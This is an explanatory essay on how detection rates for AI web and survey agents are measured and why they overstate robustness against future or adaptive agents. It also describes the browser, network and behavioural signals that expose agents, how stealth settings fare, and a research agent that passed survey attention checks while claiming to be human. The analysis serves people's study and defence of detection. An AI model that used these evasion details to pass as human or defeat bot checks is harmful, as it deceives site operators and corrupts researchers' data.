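# Why detection rates measured against today's AI agents overstate future robustness

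## What a detection rate measures

AI agent detection means working out whether a person or an AI agent is behind some online activity. An agent here is software that uses an AI model to act in a person's place, for example by filling in a survey or browsing a shop. Survey companies want to keep agents out of their data, and many websites want to know how much of their traffic is human. Universities and news organisations face a related problem with AI-generated text, images and recordings. All of them can buy or build a detector, which labels a session, text, image or recording as human-made or machine-made. Developers often report success rates of 95 to 100%, nearly always from tests on the AI systems available at the time.

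The claim "our system detects AI agents with 99% accuracy" is of little use to a buyer unless the company also reports how many genuine people the system wrongly flagged, which agents it was tested on, and whether anyone tried to get past it. Sometimes the small print narrows the claim a great deal. Fingerprint's *AI Agent Detection*, a product page, advertises "100% accuracy" in verifying signed agents, which identify themselves by attaching a cryptographic signature to their requests, and this is a different and easier task than catching an agent that hides.

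### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector uses signals, which are observable traits such as cursor movement, browser properties, wording or account history. It combines them into a score and flags every case whose score reaches a threshold. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) writes this rule as D(s) ≥ γ, where D(s) is the score that detector D assigns to a text s and γ is the threshold. Commercial products follow the same pattern. The web security company Cloudflare scores each request from 1 to 99, according to its customer guide *Challenge bad bots*, and low scores suggest automation. The guide suggests extra checks for scores from 2 to 29, but site owners can choose another cut-off to suit their "tolerance for false positives".

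An invented example shows what the threshold does. A detector scores 1,000 sessions on a website, 200 produced by agents and 800 by people. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the session looks more like a machine's.

| Score | Agent sessions | Human sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 120 | 4 |
| 50 to 89 | 60 | 36 |
| 10 to 49 | 16 | 160 |
| 0 to 9 | 4 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

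With the threshold at 50, the detector flags 120 + 60 = 180 agent sessions and 4 + 36 = 40 human ones. Four common measures follow from those counts:

- The detection rate is the share of machine-made cases that the detector flags: 180 / 200 = 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of genuine human cases that it wrongly flags: 40 / 800 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are machine-made: 180 / (180 + 40) = 82%.
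- Accuracy is the share of all cases that it labels correctly: (180 + 760) / 1,000 = 94%.

Accuracy is the highest of the three success measures and probably the least useful. It combines both kinds of error and depends heavily on how many agents are in the test. A detector that never flagged anything would score 80% here, because 800 of the 1,000 sessions are human. If only 10 of the sessions came from agents, the same detector would score the advertised 99%. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of sessions that come from agents, and it falls as agents become rarer even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

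Lowering the threshold catches more agents but wrongly flags more people. At a threshold of 90, the detector catches 120 of 200 agent sessions (60%) and wrongly flags 4 of 800 people (0.5%). At 10, it catches 196 of 200 agent sessions (98%) and wrongly flags 200 of 800 people (25%). At 0, it flags every agent and every person. A seller that doesn't have to report false positives can therefore reach any detection rate by adjusting the threshold.

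Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained thousands of small detectors on different combinations of signals. One that relied on a single signal caught 100% of agents because it labelled every session an agent. Its precision was 0.33, the share of agents in the test. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, describes a milder case from Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. Prolific tested several methods, including a set of visual illusions meant to fool AI models. No agent passed all of the illusions, so the detection rate was 100%, but 29% of the human participants also failed.

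The same threshold can also produce very different false positive rates in different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces false positive rates from RAID, a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.00% of the human texts, while GLTR, another detector, flagged 99.3%. Raising GLTR's threshold to 0.95 reduced its rate to 0.05%. Evaluators usually address this by choosing a threshold that gives a false positive rate of 1% or 5%, then reporting the detection rate at that threshold.

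Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold and report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine-made case above a random human one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one agent session and one human session. Counting a pair in the same score band as half a win, the wins come to:

120 × (796 + 2) + 60 × (760 + 18) + 16 × (600 + 80) + 4 × 300 = 154,520

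Dividing by 160,000 gives a high AUROC of 0.97, but this detector still misses 40% of agents when it is allowed to wrongly flag no more than one person in 200. The gap between AUROC and detection rate can be much wider in practice. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) cites a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate. For the same reason, *ARB* (2026), another benchmark for text detectors, uses detection at a 1% false positive rate as its main measure and AUROC as a secondary one.

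Averages can also hide differences in the opposite direction. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) describes two hypothetical detectors. The first identifies 1% of machine-written texts with certainty and guesses on the rest, while the second is right 50.5% of the time on all texts. Their average accuracy is the same (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505), but only the first would be useful to someone who must avoid false accusations.

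### Three claims behind one number

People can draw very different conclusions from a detection rate, even one reported with a proper false positive rate. The narrowest is that the detector caught the samples in the test. A broader one is that it would catch other agents in use today, and the broadest is that it would catch agents built after it goes into service. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, but sellers and buyers often move from the narrowest to the broadest without noticing.

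A careful experiment is enough to support the claim about the samples. The tester must know which cases are machine-made, report both error rates, and keep the test sessions apart from those used to build the detector. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) did this for seven browsing agents and 56 students who carried out the same tasks on a purpose-built website. They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. Using behaviour such as typing and scrolling, it reached an F1 score (a single number that combines precision and detection rate) of 0.9994. However, all seven agents appeared in both sets, so the result applies to new sessions from agents the classifier had already seen. *FP-Agent* acknowledges this limited coverage and adds that future agents may behave more like people.

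To support the claim about other agents in use today, a detector must be tested on agents that played no part in building it, ideally a fair sample of those in circulation. Results tend to be worse in such tests. *UniGADD* (2026), which presents a detector of deepfakes (synthetic images that pass for real ones), reports 92.47% accuracy on image generators used in training and an average of 83.63% on generators left out of training. Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors to separate people from simulated conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions of an AI agent. One detector caught every session, and the other three missed 30%, 34.5% and 39.1% of them. The misses disappeared once the training data included agent sessions. A seller's choice of test material can matter even more. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2025 that a text detector advertised as "98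 percent" accurate was only 53% accurate on general-purpose writing.

An agent that a detector identifies easily after training on it may be hard to recognise as unfamiliar when it is left out of training. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 14 AI models was driving a browser. With all 14 in the training data, it identified the best-recognised model, Seed-2.0-Lite, with an F1 of 96% on one dataset. They then removed one model at a time from training and tested whether the classifier could tell that the missing model was unfamiliar. For most models it had modest success, with an AUROC above 0.60. For Seed-2.0-Lite it did worse than guessing on three of the four datasets, with AUROCs of 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46. Telling models apart is a different task from separating agents from people, so the numbers do not transfer directly,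 but the pattern is a reason for caution about any detector tested only on agents in its training data.

The broadest claim, that a detector will catch future agents, is the hardest to support because no sample of those agents exists on the day of sale. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes a situation like the buyer's, in which a detector has learned from known image generators, has a fixed threshold, and has no labelled examples from later generators. Evidence for the claim can come from freezing a detector and testing it on agents released afterwards, or from having capable people try to defeat it before launch. A good reason to think that a signal would be hard to remove also helps. Without such evidence, the claim is a forecast, and not every seller would make it. CloudResearch, which sells agent detection to survey researchers, says that within months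 developers could engineer away the behaviour that reveals current agents.

### Static and adaptive rates

Most of the figures above come from static tests, which use a fixed set of agents or samples that do not change in response to the detector. Outside the laboratory, adaptive adversaries and drift can change the results. An adaptive adversary is someone who changes an agent or its output in response to a detector to avoid being flagged. Drift is a change over time in the detector's inputs, whether or not anyone is trying to evade detection. For example, a company causes drift if it makes its agent scroll more smoothly purely to please customers.

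In computer security, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. Researchers set out the attacker's limits in a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They recommend assuming that the adversary knows the defence's inner workings, and consider an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". This is partly because an adversary searches for rare failures that random testing would probably miss. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

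The difference between the two kinds of test fits in a little notation. Hold the detector and its threshold fixed, and let r(a) be its detection rate against agent a. For tested agents a₁ to aₙ, the static rate S is the average:

S = [r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(aₙ)] / n

Let B be the adversary's budget, meaning the money, time, skill and access available. The adaptive rate A(B) is the lowest detection rate over all agents that the adversary can build within it:

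A(B) = min r(a), over every agent a within budget B

If all the tested agents fall within the budget, the adaptive rate cannot exceed the static rate:

A(B) ≤ r(aᵢ) for each tested agent aᵢ, since a minimum is no larger than any member of its set.

Averaging over all n tested agents gives A(B) ≤ [r(a₁) + … + r(aₙ)] / n = S.

The static and adaptive rates can differ substantially even if the adversary doesn't modify any agent. Suppose the 200 invented agent sessions came from five agents with 40 sessions each, and the detector, with its threshold at 50, caught 40, 40, 39, 37 and 24 of them. The static rate is 180 / 200 = 90%. But the detector catches the fifth agent only 24 / 40 = 60% of the time, and an adversary can choose to use that agent. The adaptive rate is therefore at most 60%, and lower if a modest effort can make the fifth agent harder to detect or find a better alternative. The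 two rates are equal only when the detector catches every tested agent equally often and nothing else within the adversary's budget evades it more often.

Testers of face recognition have used a similar idea for years, because impostors try to fool these systems with photographs and masks. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) notes that the international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, requires testers to consider each type of attack separately. A mask that works therefore shows up in the results even when the average is good. *Face Presentation Attack Detection in Learned Color-liked Space* (2018) adds that the standard's error rates allow for the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation in the worst case.

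The adaptive rate is much harder to measure than to define. A tester can estimate an average by sampling a few hundred cases, but nobody can try every agent within a budget, so the lowest detection rate found is only an upper bound on the true minimum. Choudhary and colleagues went further than most by testing their improved detector against unmodified agents and four increasingly elaborate disguises. It caught all 2,299 sessions. They assume an adversary who knows which signals the detector uses but has to act through ordinary browser automation software, and they say that methods outside that limit would probably require different detection approaches. The 100% rate is therefore good evidence about the disguises they tried, but weaker evidence about others within the same budget.

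The inequality can also fail if the test includes an agent too costly for the adversary in question, such as one that a well-funded laboratory built specially. It compares two rates for the same detector at the same threshold, but a defender who updates the detector changes r(a) for every agent and may raise the minimum. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that altering the timing of agents' actions badly weakened their classifier, and that retraining it on the altered sessions largely restored its performance. The inequality therefore does not prove that defenders must lose, but a buyer who leaves a detector unchanged should read its static rate as an upper limit on its performance against an adversary who could afford any of the agents in the test.

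## The signals that give today's web agents away

A website's operator first sees a visitor's network address, then the connection handshake, the request headers and the properties of the browser. If the visitor stays, the operator can also record cursor movements and typing, and may have an account history to check. Today's agents differ from people at nearly every stage. Some differences are accidents of current software, such as a default setting that a developer never changed, and an update can remove them without making the agent worse. Others are harder to remove, because doing so takes money, time or some of the speed that makes an agent worth using. Accidental signals can greatly raise a detector's static rate, but they add little to its adaptive rate, since even an adversary with a tiny budget can remove them.

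### What a website can observe

Every request carries a network address, and commercial databases record which addresses belong to data centres and which to home broadband customers. An agent that runs in a company's cloud may therefore stand out before it loads a page. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, checked the addresses of several agents against one such database, which listed 88% of the addresses of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent as hosting infrastructure. The figures for the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern were only 2% and 1%, because both companies route traffic through home connections. Removing this signal costs money, but evidently not a prohibitive amount. An agent that runs on its user's own computer already has an ordinary home or office address.

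Another signal comes from the handshake before any page loads, when the browser sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of the list depend on the software, and researchers condense them into a short code called the JA4 fingerprint. Fayolle and colleagues found 21 different codes in their data. One was unique to ChatGPT Agent, but agents that drove an ordinary copy of Chrome often had the same codes as people using Chrome.

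In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of six agents. They consider the handshake the hardest trait to imitate, because it means customising part of the browser's encryption software, but they did not test this ranking. It seems right for a program that pretends to be Chrome, whereas an agent that runs inside Chrome has the genuine handshake automatically. The order of encryption methods in the handshake split the six agents into two groups, but Kang and colleagues think this probably reflects the machines that hosted the agents rather than the agents themselves, since Chrome changes the order according to the hardware.

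Some of the most obvious accidental signals are in request headers, the short text fields that give details such as the browser's name, version and preferred language. Many automated browsers run "headless" (without a visible window), and Chrome's headers show this by default. In tests by Kang and colleagues, every request from the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents contained this marker. Browser Use left it out of one header but usually included it in another, and 89% of its requests combined headers in ways that no real browser would.

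In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) measured how much websites depend on the labels in browser headers. They visited 10,000 popular sites with automated browsers that used no AI. Sites blocked Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, 15.2% of the time when it ran headless (without a visible window) and 7.2% of the time when it ran with a window. Of the sites that blocked only the headless version, 75% let it in after the researchers changed only its headers. The other 25% still blocked it, presumably because they checked something deeper.

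Once a page has loaded, its scripts can query the browser for its screen size, fonts, processor core count and permissions. They can also read a flag that browsers set when software is controlling them, and Gundelach and colleagues found that 34% of the sites they successfully scanned do so. Cloud agents tend to run on identical machines with unusual specifications. Wang and colleagues' study of seven agents recorded ChatGPT Agent with a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, and Fayolle and colleagues later reported the same values. These values are useful for detection only as long as OpenAI keeps the configuration.

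HUMAN Security's guide *AI Agent Detection* (2026) describes even plainer traces. The agent Genspark inserted an element with its own name into every page it opened, and Manus ran with a browser extension called "Manus Helper". HUMAN, which sells bot detection, reports that every agent it examined relied on at least one of three well-known automation tools, and argues that agents are therefore detectable today. Claude for Chrome may be an exception, because Fayolle and colleagues describe it as an extension that works inside the user's browser without an external automation tool.

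Browser properties often identify the machine better than they identify whoever is using it. Wang and colleagues found that three different agents running on the same Mac had identical browser fingerprints. With browser properties alone, their classifier reached an F1 of 0.82, far below its near-perfect score with behaviour alone.

The behavioural differences are large. Every agent in that study made the cursor jump to its target before clicking, rather than moving it continuously. The coordinates that HUMAN published for ChatGPT Agent show similar jumps. Some agents pasted text or filled a field in one step. Three others typed, averaging 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys. People typed much more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

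Much of this is accidental too. Skyvern's typing rhythm came from a fixed value in its source code. Claude for Chrome normally filled a field in one step, but it typed individual keystrokes when prompted to. A convincing human rhythm would be less practical, if only because an agent that types at human speed takes as long as a human to fill in a form. Kang and colleagues also rate behaviour as relatively hard to imitate, but again they did not test this.

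Web agents pause in characteristic ways because the underlying model has to process the page before each action. The classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained to tell models apart relied mainly on these pauses. After retraining on sessions with random delays, it relied more on where the agent clicked and which kinds of keys it pressed. These choices may be harder to disguise than timing because they are part of how the model carries out the task, but a prompt can still change them. When the researchers prescribed a browsing procedure in the prompt, the classifier's F1 on one shopping task fell from 0.917 to 0.443, and it recovered to 0.955 only after retraining.

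Account history is probably the hardest signal to fake from scratch, since no software update can produce two years of ordinary purchases, but little research has measured it. Three of the fingerprinting studies used purpose-built websites, and Lugoloobi and colleagues sent their agents to Wikipedia and Amazon with a fresh browser for every session. The closest evidence concerns cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. Fayolle and colleagues found that Browser Use and another agent, Crawl4AI, started each visit without old cookies unless configured otherwise, whereas Claude for Chrome could inherit them from its user's browser. An agent that works through its owner's account also has the owner's real history. A long record therefore helps a site distinguish established customers from newly invented ones, but it is poor evidence that a person is at the keyboard.

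### Twelve tools and nine defended websites

An operator would normally combine several of these signals. To see how well that works, Fayolle and colleagues built ten honeypot websites, which exist only to attract and record automated visitors. Each had a clock, some text and a short form. One site was unprotected, and the other nine had the following defences:

- a robots.txt file, which asks automated visitors to stay away;
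- a filter that rejects browser names associated with bots;
- Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background;
- a CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo;
- Anubis, which makes the browser complete a computation before the page loads;
- Cloudflare's Turnstile, which checks the browser and sometimes presents a challenge;
- Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode and its blocker for AI bots;
- robots.txt, the name filter, Prosopo and Anubis together;
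- robots.txt, the name filter and all the Cloudflare tools together.

Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, the researchers sent 12 tools to these sites. Three were simple downloading programs (cURL, wget and scrapy) and three were scripted browsers (Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer). The other six were AI web agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. To pass, an agent generally had to submit the form with a code from the live page.

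OpenClaw passed all nine defences with both Claude models tested. Claude for Chrome passed all nine with Sonnet 4.5, but with Opus 4.5 it failed on the Prosopo CAPTCHA and on the combination that included it. ChatGPT Agent failed only on Turnstile and the combination that included it.

Some of the failures reflect the agent's behaviour more than the strength of the defence. Claude for Chrome refused to attempt the Prosopo CAPTCHA 20 times, and the researchers counted refusals as blocks. Scrapy stayed out of the site with the robots.txt file because it obeys such files by default. An operator who relied on either result would be depending on the developer's goodwill.

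Two of the agents offer settings meant to hide automation. Counting passes in the paper's results gives a mixed picture:

| Agent and setting | Defended sites passed, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Crawl4AI, ordinary | 5 |
| Crawl4AI, "stealth" | 4 |
| Crawl4AI, "undetected browser" | 6 |
| Browser Use in the cloud, ordinary | 6 or 7, depending on the model |
| Browser Use in the cloud, "stealth" | 4 |

Fayolle and colleagues conclude that stealth settings often make agents easier to detect. Crawl4AI's stealth mode altered some of the properties the browser reports, producing combinations rarely seen in real browsing. One permission had a value that doesn't exist in the web standard. Browser Use's stealth mode sent its traffic from data-centre addresses, 98% of which had a record of abuse, whereas its ordinary mode used home connections. The researchers could not tell whether this difference was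 deliberate.

Evasion can backfire, but a competent developer could correct these mistakes. The "undetected browser" setting already did better overall than ordinary Crawl4AI. It got past Cloudflare's bot blocker and the Cloudflare combination, which had both stopped the ordinary version, but it failed reCAPTCHA.

### How well the combined signals work

An agent can pass a defence and still be distinguishable from a person. Fayolle and colleagues used the recorded signals to train a classifier that labels each visit as human or as a particular tool. They excluded the simple downloading programs, which left 1,370 visits. They then trained the classifier on a random 80% of these and tested it on the rest, repeating the process ten times. Kang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 30 sessions from each of their six agents, 30 people and three conventional crawlers. The table shows the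 accuracy each team achieved with different signals.

| Signals | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% | – |
| Handshake | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| Address and handshake | 80.6% | – |
| Request headers | – | 82.0% |
| Browser properties, including headers | 93.1% | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 85.7% |
| Cursor, typing and other behaviour | – | 100% |
| All signals that the team collected | 99.3% | 100% |

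It makes sense that combining signals improves detection, since agents that share a network address may still differ in their browsers, and a disguise has to be consistent across all of the signals to succeed. Both studies are good evidence that the agents of early to mid-2026, in their usual configurations, leave enough traces for a classifier to recognise them, including OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, which had passed every defence.

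The evidence about people is much thinner. The human data in Fayolle and colleagues consists of 40 visits that the authors made themselves, from two Linux machines. A random fifth of the data contains about eight of those visits. Suppose the classifier had made no mistake on any of the 40, and treat them as independent. The highest false positive rate p that is still compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level follows from:

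(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 7%

A false positive rate of 7% would be too high for most commercial websites. The true uncertainty is larger, because 40 visits from two machines are weaker evidence than 40 visits from unrelated users.

The classifier may also have learned irrelevant features of the test. In the list of telling browser attributes, the most characteristic screen size is 2560 × 1440 for the human visits and 1920 × 1080 for both OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, even though the people and the agents used the same two machines. Perhaps the people had a larger monitor attached. Kang and colleagues have a related problem, since their 30 participants used the researchers' own laptop. Their behavioural result is less exposed to this problem, because accuracy with all the remaining signals stayed at 100% after they removed the features most likely to identify a particular machine or network.

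Fayolle and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other browsers, operating systems or hardware, and that other or future agents may behave differently. They also found agents on users' own computers much harder to identify than cloud agents. The address and handshake of a user's computer are genuine, so there is no inconsistency between layers to find, and detection depends mainly on browser properties. The study did not measure cursor movement or typing, which might have helped identify these agents.

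### Whether the signals survive an update

None of the four fingerprinting studies from 2026 tested its detector, unchanged, on later versions of the same agents. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study and expect their classifier to need continual updates. This gap seems to matter even over short periods. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools during a four-month project. Wang and colleagues saw little drift in most of the commercial agents they studied, but ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed while they were collecting data.

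Some experiments come close to a retest. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third. With behaviour alone, F1 fell from almost 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. This drop shows that part of what the classifier had learned was specific to the task. Adding browser properties brought F1 back to at least 0.93. The scores include confusion between agents, so they don't measure how many people the classifier would have wrongly flagged.

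Lugoloobi and colleagues kept the AI models but replaced the harness, the program that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes. A classifier trained on agents using one harness performed almost at chance on agents using the other. Training on both harnesses restored F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81, so the models were still recognisable, but a defender would first have needed labelled examples from the new harness. A detector that only has to separate agents from people might do better, but any detector trained on agents with a single harness could lose accuracy when the harness changes.

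Two of the studies give a rough idea of how an individual signal can change. Wang and colleagues found that Skyvern version 0.2.23 typed with about 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, while ChatGPT Agent pasted its text. When Kang and colleagues tested agents under the same names, Skyvern entered text without any keystrokes and the ChatGPT agent typed character by character. The versions, models and set-ups differed, and neither team intended the comparison, so it cannot show what caused the change. But a detector that looked for Skyvern's 10-millisecond rhythm would have had no keystrokes to measure in the second study, although text that appears without keystrokes is itself suspicious.

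## Small tests on agents chosen by the defender, the case of online surveys

In November 2025, a political scientist reported that his AI agent had passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in online surveys. Over the next three months, two companies that recruit survey participants reported that their detectors had caught 100% of AI agents. Both of these widely quoted results can be true, because attention checks test an agent's answers, while the detectors mostly examine how it uses the browser. One successful agent is enough to show that evasion is possible, but the strength of a claim to catch agents in general depends on how many agents the tester tried and who chose them.

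### An agent that passed 99.8% of attention checks

Attention checks are questions with an obvious right answer, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree". Researchers use them to catch people who click through a survey without reading it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent to test whether these and similar checks would stop an AI system. One part of the agent read each survey page and entered the answers, with simulated reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main experiments), chose the answers. For each run, the model received a persona with an age, income, education and home state, and it kept a record of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. A general prompt of about 500 words instructed it to answer as that person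 would.

The main test used 20 attention checks from published research. They covered following instructions, reading comprehension, reasoning and promises to pay attention. The agent answered each one 300 times, with a new persona for each run, and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials:

(6,000 − 10) / 6,000 = 99.8%

Even if each error fell in a different run, 290 of the 300 runs (97%) would have passed all 20 checks. The agent also never claimed an impossible experience, such as having visited the moon. When asked to type one number if it was human and another if it was an AI model, it always typed the number for human.

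The agent did nearly as well on "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for an AI model but too hard for most people, such as writing a program in Fortran. Succeeding at these tasks can reveal that a respondent is an AI, and the agent declined them 97.7% of the time. That figure deserves less weight than the 99.8% on attention checks, because Westwood developed the prompt partly on questions of this kind, then left it unchanged for the attention checks. The agent also named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which he considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

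404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent had "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time". This claim is broader than what the experiment tested. To save time, Westwood generated the answers without running the part of the agent that imitates human mouse movements and typing, so the 6,000 trials contain no such behaviour for a detector to examine. He documents an example of the full process and says that the agent entered data on survey pages with a reCAPTCHA badge. He gives no evasion rate against behavioural detectors or against the checks that a recruitment company runs on its members.

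### The dispute over what this showed

In Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, five survey researchers argue that the study and related work confuse three different things:

- people who use an AI model to help with their answers, typically to open-ended questions;
- simple agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link;
- agents that live inside a managed panel (a company's pool of registered participants) and complete surveys there without human involvement.

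They place the 2025 experiment in the second category. An agent in the third would also need a credible account history and would have to evade monitoring that compares behaviour across many surveys. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, CloudResearch cofounder Leib Litman similarly compared the experiment to taking money from a piggy bank rather than a bank vault.

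The distinction does limit what the experiment can show. Westwood concedes part of it, noting that an attacker would have to create accounts and then be sampled by a panel. But it also limits the companies' own tests, which had agents complete a single survey too. An agent that had already passed identity checks and months of monitoring would probably be better built than a commercial assistant given a survey link, so catching the assistant is weak evidence that the companies could catch such an agent.

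Rothschild and colleagues are only partly right when they also complain that the withheld code makes the central claims impossible to validate. Westwood published the code that generates and analyses the answers, but withheld the scripts that enter them into Qualtrics, a popular survey platform, because he feared misuse. Other researchers can therefore repeat the attention-check experiment, but can't examine how human the mouse movements and typing look, which a behavioural detector would need to test.

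According to the reply, its co-author Andrew Gordon works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. *PNAS*, which had published the original study, rejected the reply in May 2026. Gordon and his co-authors then posted it as submitted.

In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon also objects that Westwood calls his agent human-like without comparing it with any humans. Westwood lists this as a limitation, but says his argument only requires the agent to be plausible enough to pass existing filters. That seems a fair answer for attention checks, but it would not be enough to support a claim that no detector could tell the agent from a person.

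According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on a later Prolific study. He pointed to the company's financial stake and said nobody could verify its claims because it had not made its detector available to outside researchers. He told the Association for Psychological Science that complicated code can detect AI in "very narrow situations" and that detection is otherwise "probably practically impossible". He offered no measurement to support the second claim, and the companies' results are evidence against it, at least for ordinary commercial agents.

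Gordon has publicly invited him to run his agent against Prolific's checks. Neither man appears to have published results, so the best-known evasive survey agent apparently remains untested against the best-known survey detectors.

### Prolific's test

In February 2026, Prolific launched a "bot authenticity check", which looks for signs of automation while a participant completes a survey. Gordon tested it on a Qualtrics survey made up of psychology tasks, personality scales and some custom questions. He recruited 125 people with the highest approval ratings on Prolific, to be confident they were genuine. Five agents each completed the survey 25 times. Four used commercial products: OpenAI's GPT Agent, Claude (through the coding tool Cursor), Perplexity and Gemini (through Google's Project Mariner). Prolific's engineers had built the fifth to take surveys without being detected.

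The survey contained seven detection methods, and the results varied enormously.

| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot authenticity check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score, threshold 0.9 | 96% | 7% |
| Three visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Two consistency checks | 30% | 15% |
| Four attention checks | 32% | 14% |
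| Two reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% |

The lower half of the table supports the warning about traditional checks, even though the company that produced the table considers the wider alarm exaggerated. Attention checks missed about two-thirds of the agent sessions. The reverse shibboleths did barely better than guessing, partly because many human respondents didn't answer "I don't know" as expected.

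Mouse tracking did much better. People averaged 85 movements per page, while most agents made 6 to 10. But Gordon cautions that the thresholds probably need adjusting for each survey, since the number of movements depends on the questions and layout. A researcher who copied the thresholds from this test could get quite different error rates.

Prolific's own check flagged none of 124 human surveys, according to Retraction Watch. This is a good result, but the true false positive rate could be above 0%. If those people were a random sample of survey participants, the same calculation as for the 40 human visits in Fayolle and colleagues' study would allow a rate of up to about 2.4%. However, Prolific had selected them for their approval ratings. New participants, or people with unusual browsers or assistive software, might trigger the check more often.

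### CloudResearch's test

CloudResearch's *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research*, published in December 2025, describes a larger test, with more than 500 survey completions by agents and more than 500 by people. The survey was a real market research questionnaire about fire-eating performers. To tell the two groups apart, CloudResearch combined behavioural signs, such as cursor paths, typing rhythm and response times, in a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for sorting cases into two groups. The company reports a 100% detection rate and a false positive rate below 1%.

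The sample is large enough to estimate the detection rate fairly precisely for sessions like those in the test. CloudResearch says that its systems classified the responses without access to the labels. It does not say whether it had fitted the regression to the same responses, which would inflate the result. It also does not say how many different agents produced the 500 completions, only that they used "multiple" models and frameworks.

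Unlike the 2025 experiment, the same test compared agents with people, at least on attention checks. Of the agents, 91.6% passed all four checks, compared with 88.4% of the people. Excluding everyone who failed a check would therefore have removed a slightly larger share of the people than of the agents.

CloudResearch made a stronger claim in 2026. *The Bot Olympics*, in which the company announces a prize for evading its detectors, reports "100% detection accuracy, zero false positives" on all commercially available agents. It gives no sample sizes, and CloudResearch itself warns that the telltale behaviour could be gone within months.

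### Five agents or 125 sessions

Prolific's result comes from 125 agent sessions but only five agents. For a buyer who expects more sessions from those same five agents, the repeats are useful. Each agent was caught 25 times out of 25. If the sessions were independent, the 95% lower bound L on the detection rate for any one of these agents would follow from:

L²⁵ = 0.05, so L ≈ 89%

In other words, if the true rate were below 89%, a clean sweep of 25 would happen less than 5% of the time.

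Most buyers want to know about other agents as well. Suppose that the detector either always catches a given agent or always misses it, and that the five agents were a random draw from all those in circulation. If the detector catches a share p of the agents in circulation, the chance that it catches all five is p⁵. The lower bound is then:

p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 55%

A detector that misses 45% of agents could therefore still get a perfect score on five of them. Treating the 125 sessions as 125 different agents would give p¹²⁵ = 0.05 and a lower bound of 97.6%, but almost all of that apparent certainty would come from running the same software again.

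Real agents may fall between these extremes, since a detector might catch an agent in some runs and miss it in others. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with a measure of how alike the members of a group are. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same agent, the effective sample size here is roughly:

125 / (1 + 24ρ)

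| Correlation ρ between runs | Effective sample size | Approximate lower bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 37 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 73% |
| 1 | 5 | 55% |

A detector's verdicts on repeated runs of the same agent are probably highly correlated. Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025), in *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, had Operator, an early browsing agent from OpenAI, complete a survey 100 times. Its responses under the same prompt were so consistent that the researchers saw little benefit in further runs. The sessions also had identical or nearly identical device settings, and their network addresses came from a narrow range. A detector that relies on such properties will tend to give the same verdict on every run.

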